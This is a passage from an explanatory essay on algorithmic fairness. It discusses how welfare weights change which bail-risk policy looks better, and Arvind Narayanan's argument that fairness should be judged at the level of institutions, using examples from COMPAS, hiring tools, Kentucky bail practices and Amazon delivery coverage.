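The tool's scores are the same in every row, but the better policy changes with the weights. With equal weights, the first policy is better. If the county gives extra weight to the harm of jailing easterners, because they are poorer and have more to lose, the second policy is better. But if most victims of crimes by easterners are easterners too, the county may think that missed hearings in the east deserve the same extra weight. The first policy is then better again.

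Choosing an objective therefore still means choosing how much weight to give each person's interests. A court that picks an error rate also makes this choice, without saying so, and the need for weights is therefore no reason to reject the approach. A westerner jailed with a score of 40% while easterners with the same score go home might still feel wronged, however high the total welfare. Someone who shares that feeling thinks fairness limits how a county may pursue welfare.

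Evidence can narrow the range of reasonable weights. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail does grave harm, so detention is justified only for people with an extremely high risk of serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify such people. If they are right, a county's decision to jail people for a 40% risk of missing court is a more serious problem than how the flags are divided between east and west.

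### Assessing the whole institution

Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, now argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair is close to a category error. An algorithm has statistical properties, but it is the institution using it, including its officials, budgets, rules and appeals, that helps or harms people. He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they hadn't committed yet, using scores that defendants find hard to understand or challenge, and equal false positive rates across races wouldn't settle whether that was just.

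Narayanan's second example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists who tested one video interview tool found that a candidate's score rose a lot when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like that could treat every race and sex equally and still demean applicants who have to perform for it. Employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs in places like shops and call centres, so the burden falls on poorer people. A fairness test of a single tool can't detect this, because everyone the tool scores is applying for the same sort of job.

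Sometimes the disparity comes from how people use the scores. Narayanan cites research that traced the widening racial gap in Kentucky's bail decisions to judges in mostly white rural counties, who relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Adjusting the scores to pass a fairness test would not have addressed that difference.

His argument also raises a problem for the welfare approach. In a 1959 paper, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can't rank their values in the abstract. They find out how much liberty they would trade for safety only by comparing particular policies. If so, a county can't just decide in advance that jail counts 1.5 times as much for easterners and have a programmer use that number. Narayanan suggests letting officials see what a model would do under different goals before they settle on one. A table like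 the one above could help them do this, since a county that dislikes every result in a row has reason to reconsider its weights.

Narayanan's claim is too strong if it means that nobody should test algorithms separately. He accepts that error rates can be useful warning signs, and he lists discriminatory tools that companies or police forces fixed or dropped after public scrutiny, such as Amazon's abandoned program for screening CVs. Similarly, changing the hospital program's label would have removed most of the measured gap without reforming the hospital. Institutions are also much harder to assess than programs, and assessing them still requires a standard of fairness.

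In 2016, an investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery found that the share of Black residents whose area had the service was less than half the share of white residents. Amazon said it had chosen areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but he argues that democratic politics, not scholarship, should set the standard for how much of the country's past injustice a company has to repair. A democratic decision would have more legitimacy than a metric chosen by the company, but it would offer less protection to a minority that keeps losing the vote. The people with most to fear from a bail algorithm are often in that position.
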